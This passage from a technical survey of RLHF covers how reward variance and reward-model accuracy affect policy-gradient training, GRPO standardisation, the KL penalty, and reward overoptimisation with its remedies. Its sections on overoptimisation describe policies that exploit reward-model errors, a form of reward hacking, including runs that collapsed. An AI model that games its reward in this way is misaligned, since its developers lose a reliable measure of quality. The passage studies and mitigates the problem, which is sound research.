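L is the maximum response length, λ is the penalty coefficient, and γ is the largest Jacobian norm in training up to that time. The formula shows the direction of the effect but is too loose to predict training time. For example, with L = 100, γ = 1, λ = 0.05, g = 0.1 and an average variance of 0.01, the minimum training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate) is less than one millionth.

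The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can make a given gain take arbitrarily long. A very inaccurate one can allow the same gain in time at most of order 1/p, where p is the starting probability of a response good enough to deliver it. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. The inaccurate one gives the good response a score of 1 and every other response a score below p, in any order. If the good response is the best of n possible responses and the model ranks all the others backwards, its accuracy is 2/n, or 0.2% for a thousand responses.

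In the example below, the policy gives each of four responses a probability of 0.25. The second reward model ranks only three of the six pairs correctly, the ones that include response D.

| Response | Ground-truth reward | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.0 |

One exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises expected ground-truth reward from 0.400 to 0.401 under the accurate reward model and to 0.433 under the inaccurate one. The drift penalty widens the difference. With λ = 0.05, the best attainable policy has an expected ground-truth reward of 0.48 under the accurate reward model and almost exactly 1 under the inaccurate one. The accurate model's narrow range of scores slows training and also lowers the reward that training finally reaches.

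The full version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy values. At almost every level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, so accurate reward models do not make training slow in general.

The third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy, even among policies with the same expected ground-truth reward. For example, one excellent explanation of why the sky is blue might use an analogy and another a kitchen experiment. One reward model gives the analogy a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for the experiment. A policy that writes the analogy a fifth of the time and the experiment once in a million attempts improves quickly under the first reward model and hardly at all under the second. A policy with these frequencies reversed does better under the second.

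All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. The first applies to any language model with a softmax output. The other two assume a tabular policy, in which every response has its own logit, so the policy can't generalise from one response to similar ones. They also prove only that such reward models exist and don't show how often ordinary training produces one.

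*MMR1* instead proves a lower bound. With REINFORCE, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least a constant times the reward variance, but the constant depends on the model and can be tiny. In the earlier example, where a good response has a probability of 0.0001, the reward variance is also about 0.0001. The squared length of the gradient, which determines the gain from a small step, is only about 0.000000015.

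Accuracy matters more in Best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-scoring response however small the margin. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for Best-of-N, so a reward model that is nearly useless for policy-gradient training can still be ideal there.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained reward models that differed mainly in where their comparison data came from. They used 80% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to train the reward models and the rest to train policies. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and used it to relabel all the pairs. They then made five training sets, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the prompts had on-policy pairs, meaning responses generated by the starting policy. The remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback responses.

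A sixth reward model copied the ground truth but multiplied the scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This scaling preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt, so the model was perfectly accurate.

| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
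| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate, squeezed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The variances are comparable because the team first normalised each reward function to a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. The total variance is then 1, so each figure in the variance column is roughly the share of variation between responses to the same prompt. The rest is variation between prompts, which the baseline removes from the gradient. Even in the ground truth, only about a quarter of the variation can guide the policy.

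The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO, sampling two responses to each prompt, and repeated every run three times. These are the correlations with the gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with ground-truth gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.507 |
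| Average of reward variance and accuracy | 0.940 |

The squeezed reward model produced much slower gains than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy even raised ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth. The order changed later, as runs on proxy rewards levelled off sooner and their ground-truth reward could then fall, which the next section covers. The more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of ground-truth reward with less drift from the starting policy.

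The negative correlations for accuracy should be interpreted cautiously, because the comparison includes a reward model built to be both perfectly accurate and nearly flat. Razin and colleagues also note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so it is unclear from those runs which of the two helped.

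The correlation of 0.98 between variance and training reward, reported earlier, is also partly an effect of scale. If two policies improve by the same number of standard deviations, the one whose reward function has the larger standard deviation gains more reward. Measuring gains in ground-truth reward avoids this problem because every run uses the same scale.

On that measure, the effect was weaker in four repeats with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, where the correlation between variance and ground-truth gain was only 0.26 to 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with gain in three of the repeats, at 0.73 to 0.89, but reached only 0.29 in the fourth. In that repeat, the five trained reward models had nearly the same variance, so variance could account for little of the difference in gain.

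### Public reward models on six policies

Razin and colleagues also used each of four public reward models to train six policies. The table gives the gain in ground-truth reward. The second row gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
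| Pythia-1B, SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

High reward variance does not guarantee a large ground-truth gain. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance on every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it gave the smallest ground-truth gain on four of the six policies. It ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' response pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other reward models.

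The evidence that different policies need different reward models is mixed. A different reward model performed best for each of the three smaller policies, although the difference between the top two on Pythia-1B was within the error of the runs. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B performed best for all three larger policies, though its lead on the last of these was too small to be meaningful.

The two Instruct policies, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, had reward variances of 0.25 to 0.34, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the other policies. They also had the smallest gains in most comparisons. A policy with more training may produce outputs that a reward model scores more similarly, but it may also have less room to improve.

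### Benchmark scores and the policies they produce

Researchers first noticed the mismatch between accuracy and results in older models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used PPO to train T5 policies to write long answers to factual questions. Their reward models varied in accuracy, for example from 0.64 to 0.77 on factuality. Reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies. The team attributed this to overfitting by the most accurate reward models.

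Reward variance explains only part of this result. The reward models that produced the best policies gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness, but less variable ones for factuality. The evidence is also limited, because Chen and colleagues used one dataset with 3,853 training examples, and the separate reward models used to evaluate the policies were hardly more accurate than the best ones used in training. For relevance, the evaluation model's accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 69% for the best training reward model.

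Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model must usually give the highest score to the one correct response among four. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, with PPO, and averaged each trained policy's results over nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on these tasks. They also measured Best-of-16 results with the same reward models.

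| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, but trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

In the first group, reward models that differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark led to almost the same performance after PPO. Very poor reward models did harm the policy, so the benchmark can rule out bad candidates. The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and the best Best-of-16 results, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with Best-of-N performance, as expected if Best-of-N needs only a good ranking.

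The flat results in the first group do not contradict the theorems, which concern the speed of learning. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training settings. This largely hides differences in speed, because a policy that learns slowly has a chance to catch up.

The drop for mismatched reward models fits the third theorem, since a reward model from another family may separate its own family's responses well but the policy's poorly. But low accuracy on the policy's responses would have the same effect, and the PPO scores don't show which explanation is right. Rewards that are simply too small are a less likely cause, because the gap remained when the team lowered the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325.

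Later work also found that general benchmarks predict training results poorly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gains from policy-gradient training, while accuracy on the training prompts predicted them much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benchmarks of individual users' preferences predict PPO results. Its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older ones. But the paper compared only six reward models, and a rank correlation across six models must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

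### Why multiplying the rewards is not enough

If the scores are too close together, multiplying them all by a constant helps, provided the reward model compresses the scores for every prompt equally. For example, multiplying 0.49 and 0.51 by 30 gives a gap of 0.6 and exactly the same gradient as scores of 0.2 and 0.8. Adam already does most of this because it rescales the total gradient. The main remaining effect is to weaken the drift penalty relative to the reward, since multiplying the rewards by 30 moves the optimum in the same way as dividing λ by 30.

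Multiplying all the scores by a constant cannot correct a reward model whose scores are flat on only some prompts. The squeezed reward model in the Pythia experiment shrank the scores on half the prompts by a factor of 1,000. Multiplying everything by 1,000 would restore those scores, but it would also enlarge the gradients from the other half by the same factor, so the other half would still dominate every update. A difference in overall scale cannot explain the experiment's results, because the team had already put all the reward functions on the same scale. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards did not change the trends, and they point out that it also amplifies sampling noise.

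GRPO can correct this kind of flatness because it rescales the rewards for each prompt separately. The correction is not exact, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. GRPO should therefore work well with the squeezed reward model, but Razin and colleagues used it only with the public ones. For the Llama-3.2-1B SFT policy, it brought the four ground-truth gains to between 0.274 and 0.290, a spread within the error of the runs. For Pythia-1B, the gains still ranged from 0.067 to 0.131.

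Per-prompt scaling does nothing when all the sampled responses get the same reward, and it helps only partly when good responses are rare, as the previous section explained. It also changes the objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes this change to the division by the standard deviation, not the choice of baseline. Prompts whose rewards vary little get more weight than they would under plain expected reward.

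### How standardisation amplifies errors

GRPO's division also magnifies scoring errors. Suppose two responses truly differ by 0.02 and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The reward model ranks about 39% of such pairs the wrong way round, whereas it would almost never do so if the true difference were 0.6. Most of these mistakes would cause small updates without the division, but GRPO makes each update as large as one from a correct ranking.

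*RAGEN-2* (2026) puts a lower limit on the damage. For K sampled responses, the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate on a prompt is at least proportional to

(variance of the reward noise) / (K × reward variance)

If the reward variance falls to a hundredth of its original value while the noise stays the same, this minimum becomes a hundred times larger. Keeping it at its old level would take a hundred times as many samples.

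Experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) support this. Removing the division improved results when rewards were continuous and noisy, as Bradley–Terry scores are, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1. RLHF uses the first kind of reward, so evidence from mathematics that the division is harmless does not apply to it.

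*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which agents rarely succeeded at long tasks and received a tiny extra reward alongside the reward for success. When every attempt in a group failed, all of the spread in rewards came from the extra reward, and dividing by that spread turned tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Training collapsed, but a version that only subtracted the mean avoided this. RLHF could have a similar problem if the rewards in a group differed only because of a small bonus, such as one for formatting.

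A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which corrects the overall scale and preserves the differences between prompts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares the two choices for language models that recommend products or other items. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can give the smallest possible lead in score the same advantage as a complete success, whereas dividing by the batch's keeps the advantage in proportion to the lead. The drawback of using the batch's is that when a prompt's scores are correct but differ only slightly, its advantages stay small. The better choice therefore depends on how far the developer can trust small differences in score.

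### Changing the scores after training

Some methods transform the scores of an existing reward model. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards within each group of responses without changing their expected value, and proves that this can increase reward variance. Such a transformation can strengthen a weak but correct signal. But it adds no information about which response is better, so it also strengthens errors, as GRPO's division does.

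*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, such as 0 and 1, and justifies this with the theorems of Razin and colleagues. It reports faster convergence and better performance. But the theorems cannot explain those gains, because they concern differences in reward between responses. Fresh noise with a mean of zero is unrelated to the response, so it averages out and leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged:

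E[(r(y) + noise) ∇log π(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

The noise makes the estimate less precise. Under GRPO, it also breaks ties, so a group with identical rewards produces a random update instead of none. Any benefit must come from a side effect of this kind, such as extra exploration.

Averaging several reward models offers some protection against a flat one. If one has a standard deviation of 0.3 on a prompt and another gives every response the same score, the average has a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging also partly cancels independent errors, which per-prompt scaling cannot do. But two reward models that rank the responses in opposite orders can cancel each other's signal. Razin and colleagues suggest using ensembles to avoid a flat objective, as well as for their usual purpose of preventing reward hacking, but did not test the idea.

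### Training for separation

On-policy comparison data has the most direct evidence behind it. In the main Pythia experiment, replacing all the stored pairs with pairs from the policy doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's responses from 0.587 to 0.660. It also lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses from 0.762 to 0.630. The mixture with 75% on-policy pairs kept nearly all of the benefit and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses by only 0.03.

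On-policy pairs increase reward variance more when the policy's responses are less familiar to the reward model. When the team first fine-tuned a policy on UltraFeedback's preferred responses, the stored pairs already resembled the policy's responses. Variance was 0.746 with no on-policy pairs and 0.755 with only on-policy pairs, although accuracy on the policy's responses still rose from 0.567 to 0.702. The labels came from ArmoRM, which is cheaper and more consistent than new human comparisons. A later section discusses which pairs are worth the expense.

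Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

The training loss can also ask for wider gaps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the version that Meta proposed for Llama 2:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

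Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and m is a margin that reflects how strongly annotators preferred one response. When the scores differ by 0.5 and there is no margin, the gradient on each score has magnitude 0.38. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.62, so training pushes the scores further apart.

Margins of this kind require annotators to rate the strength of each preference. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead uses labels that indicate which of two preferences is stronger. Its basic loss does not limit the margins, which made the gradients unstable and could cause the loss to explode. The method therefore also prevents the margins from changing too quickly.

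A margin that widened every gap by the same factor would achieve little, because normalisation would remove the extra scale. The gaps between responses to the same prompt must grow relative to the differences between prompts and to the errors in the scores. The loss term that Li and colleagues use for safety costs does not guarantee this, because it rewards variance over a whole batch, divided by the entropy of the preference labels. They tested it on control tasks, but in a language-model batch with many prompts, a reward model could lower this loss by scoring some prompts higher than others, which would not strengthen the policy gradient.

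Wider gaps can also do harm if they separate equally good responses. One part of RewardBench 2 tests for this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If it scores "red" far above "green", reward variance will be high and the policy will quickly learn to say "red", even though both answers are correct.

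## The penalty for drifting from the starting model, and rewards that stop tracking quality

The KL penalty is meant to limit how far a policy drifts from its reference model, and a policy that learns to answer "red" every time has drifted a long way. If the coefficient λ is too high, the penalty stalls learning, but if it is too low, the policy can reach responses that the reward model scores very inaccurately.

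### The optimum of the penalised objective

The optimum stated earlier takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Write the proposed optimum as

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

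J(π) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by λ times its divergence from π*. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, credit the solution to Rafailov and colleagues (2023).

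Z cancels when we compare two responses a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ)

The table applies this to a response that scores one point more than its rival but starts with odds of 1 to 10,000.

| λ | Odds multiplied by | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 to 3,700 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1 to 67 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 48,500 to 1 |

Halving λ squares the multiplier, so a modest change in λ can determine whether the better response stays rare or becomes the norm. The two responses are equally likely when λ is 1/ln(10,000), or about 0.11. For a 200-token response to reach a multiplier of 22,000, each token needs to become only about 5% more likely.

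### Telling a finished run from a stuck one

The odds formula gives a test for a run whose reward has levelled off. Take a good response b that the policy seldom writes, found for example by Best-of-N, and a typical response a. Then measure how far training has shifted their relative log-probability:

shift = log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) − log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

At the optimum, the shift equals (r(b) − r(a))/λ. With a reward gap of 1 and λ = 0.1, the optimal shift is 10. If the observed shift is 0.3, the objective still strongly favours b and the optimiser is stuck. With the same gap and λ = 1, the optimal shift is 1, and a run that has reached it is finished.

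The test needs a rare response because, in a stuck run, the common responses have similar rewards and their probabilities have barely changed, so they appear to satisfy the formula. The test also works better when averaged over many pairs, because a network that uses the same weights for all prompts cannot adjust each response independently.

### Reward gained per unit of drift

The same solution shows how much reward a given amount of drift can yield. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation STD, the optimal policy gains STD²/λ in expected reward and has a KL divergence of STD²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

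gain = STD · √(2 · KL)

For other distributions, the gain in reward grows approximately with the square root of the divergence when the divergence is small, so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence.

This is the gain in proxy reward. If the proxy and the ground truth are jointly normal and have a correlation of ρ over the reference model's responses, the ground-truth gain is

ρ · STD_G · √(2 · KL)

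where STD_G is the standard deviation of the ground truth. The spread of the proxy's scores has dropped out. It determines how far the policy moves at a given λ, while the correlation determines how much ground-truth reward each unit of drift brings, a quantity known as KL efficiency. The table compares two imaginary reward models, with STD_G set to 1.

| | Accurate, narrow scores | Less accurate, wide scores |
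|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ground truth | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| KL at λ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Ground-truth gain at λ = 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| Ground-truth gain at KL = 2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

When both reward models are used with the same λ, the less accurate one appears to be more than five times as good. The more accurate one does better when both policies have drifted equally far, but reaching that drift with it requires a λ of 0.05. Fixing the number of training steps creates the same bias as fixing λ, because more widely spread scores also produce larger gradients. A developer who compares reward models with fixed settings will therefore tend to favour whichever moves the policy furthest.

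The results of Razin and colleagues fit this pattern. Their accurate reward models were usually more KL-efficient, even when training with them was slow. RM-Gemma-2B, whose scores were widely spread, often produced the least ground-truth reward.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse response

In practice, ground-truth reward often falls while the proxy keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. According to the last formula, this should not happen as long as the correlation is positive. Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

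Ordinary noise only partly explains why rewards stop tracking quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a proxy that equals the ground truth plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise has as much variance as the ground truth, half of any gain in the score is real and half comes from selecting responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. The responses still improve, though by less than their scores suggest, so a decline in quality requires errors of another kind.

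One possibility is that the reward model makes a few very large errors. Suppose a strange response has a starting probability of one in 485 million, and the reward model overrates it by five points. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, this error multiplies the response's odds by e⁵⁰ at the penalised optimum, which easily outweighs its rarity. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a case study in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

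Errors can also grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this as distribution shift. The reward model is trained to best fit people's choices between responses from the SFT model. If the network cannot represent human preferences exactly, some errors are unavoidable, and training leaves them on responses the SFT model rarely produces. The best fit for a later policy's responses would be different, and even unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's responses would not solve this.

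In one task used to illustrate the problem, each action is a point on a plane and the reward model has only four hidden units. The reward model ranked the starting policy's actions well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the true reward rose and then declined.

### The curves measured in 2022

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies and tracked the gold score. The reinforcement-learning runs used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

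With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- Best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes the losses that build up with drift. The formulas peak at d = α/(2β) for Best-of-N and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The team chose the Best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size of reward model, so the advantage of a larger reward model appeared only in β. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

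Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than Best-of-N for the same gain, measured by KL divergence, so a KL limit that suits one method does not suit the other. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The larger policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's.

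Changing the penalty weight λ did not change the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from the starting model. A higher λ only made the score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. A quadratic in d, like the Best-of-N formula, fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall in quality than for the logarithmic term.

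The largest gold model in this line of work has 70 billion parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used it to label up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how far a policy should drift, given the number of comparisons M behind its reward model. In their theory, with normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most

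σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ground truth, K is the KL budget, and p is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, this is the square-root rule derived above. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more drift adds risk but no further gain. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise this threshold by only about 2.3 nats (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural).

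In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly with √log M. For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But plain log M explained 99.0%, and the difference was not significant, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for this exact form. Aouad and colleagues used Best-of-N and a reweighting of 8,192 stored responses per prompt that imitates the penalised optimum. They did not train any policies, so their KL budgets do not carry over directly to PPO or GRPO.

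How far a policy can safely drift from its starting model varies between policies, so a KL limit tuned on one is not a safe default for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an objective without a reference model and found that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy overoptimised severely at a KL that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions reached without immediate collapse.

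Overoptimisation can also be sudden. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained four models with PPO on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and used GPT-5-nano to judge the responses. With Gemma2-9B, the proxy reward rose while quality fell between steps 1,500 and 2,500. Then the proxy reward collapsed too, and the win rate against the SFT model fell to zero. Llama3.1-8B collapsed between steps 2,600 and 4,200. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually without collapsing, so model size alone does not explain the difference.

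### Early stopping and a stronger penalty

The simplest remedy is to save checkpoints and keep the one that does best on human ratings or with a separate judge.

Raising the penalty coefficient λ can also help. When Fu and colleagues increased it from 0.01 to 0.1 with Gemma2-2B, the proxy reward fell and the win rate rose. A ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. The λ result agrees with the 2022 finding that a penalty works like early stopping. Both the penalty and early stopping hold the policy back from good changes as well as bad ones, so they prevent damage without making the reward model more accurate.

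### Bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then saturates. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference response and applies the logistic function:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

Raising the lead over the reference from 0 to 1 increases this reward by 0.23, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Very high scores, which are the most likely to be errors, therefore have little influence. The method deliberately creates the low reward variance that causes stalls elsewhere, but only after the policy has moved well ahead of the reference. A bounded reward also makes the KL penalty more reliable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(1/λ), however large the reward model's errors are.

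The table shows results for Gemma2-2B after one epoch of PPO. DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's responses with the SFT model's, and the win rate is adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Weights of five reward models averaged (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
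| Quality score separated from length (ODIN) | 0.0% | 1.36 | 3,672 |
| Regularised reward-model training | 0.0% | 1.45 | 1,868 |
| Standardised score | 0.0% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Score clipped around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between its minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Log of the logistic function (LSC) | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

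Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise along with the scores.

These figures come from a fixed point in training, so they show how well each method holds up when training is not stopped early. Fu and colleagues say that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, and in their runs the training reward levelled off during that period, which gave a usable signal to stop. The comparison used a λ of only 0.005, so it does not show that PAR beats a well-tuned KL penalty. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which supports their view that bounded rewards help mainly by keeping PPO's critic stable.

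### Refreshed reward models

Another approach corrects the reward model as the policy moves. The most direct way is to collect new human comparisons, but Ackermann and colleagues (2025) reuse the old ones. They pause training, retrain the reward model and continue. In the retraining, each old pair has the weight

w = π(preferred) π(rejected) / (π_SFT(preferred) π_SFT(rejected))

where π is the current policy. If both responses have become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. In theory, this fits the reward model to the responses the policy writes now.

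Three rounds of this method beat ordinary training throughout on a task of summarising Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged the results, which are win rates against reference summaries.

| Policy | Ordinary PPO or GRPO | Refreshed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |

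Only the Pythia 1B result averages several runs. The team also tried a range of λ values for ordinary PPO with that policy. Tuning improved its gold score, but using the refreshed reward model still gave a higher best score and a higher score at a given KL.

The weighting may explain only part of the improvement. Exact weights vary enormously, so the team raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely then loses only about 10% of its weight. The method also measures drift from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

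*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's internal activations to the reward model during training. The paper reports that these activations differ clearly between overoptimised and normal responses.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model as it is and steer the policy towards regions where it is more accurate. They replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the length of the policy gradient:

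maximise E[r(x, y)] − γ ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The argument assumes that true quality changes smoothly, so two very similar responses should deserve similar rewards. If the proxy scores them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one. A policy that sits on a narrow peak of the proxy reward is therefore likely to be exploiting an error, and penalising the gradient favours broad peaks instead.

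The method computes the gradient, moves the weights a small distance along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to estimate the effect of the penalty. In a test on mathematics problems, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

A penalty on gradients should do little harm to a policy that is stuck on a plateau, even though the gradient there is already too small. The penalty's effect on the update is proportional to the curvature multiplied by the gradient, and both are small when reward variance is low.

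The team compared the method with the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The team tuned the strength of each penalty and used early stopping in every run, which makes this comparison fairer to the KL penalty than the PAR comparison.

| Qwen 2.5 policy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
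| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with periodic reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

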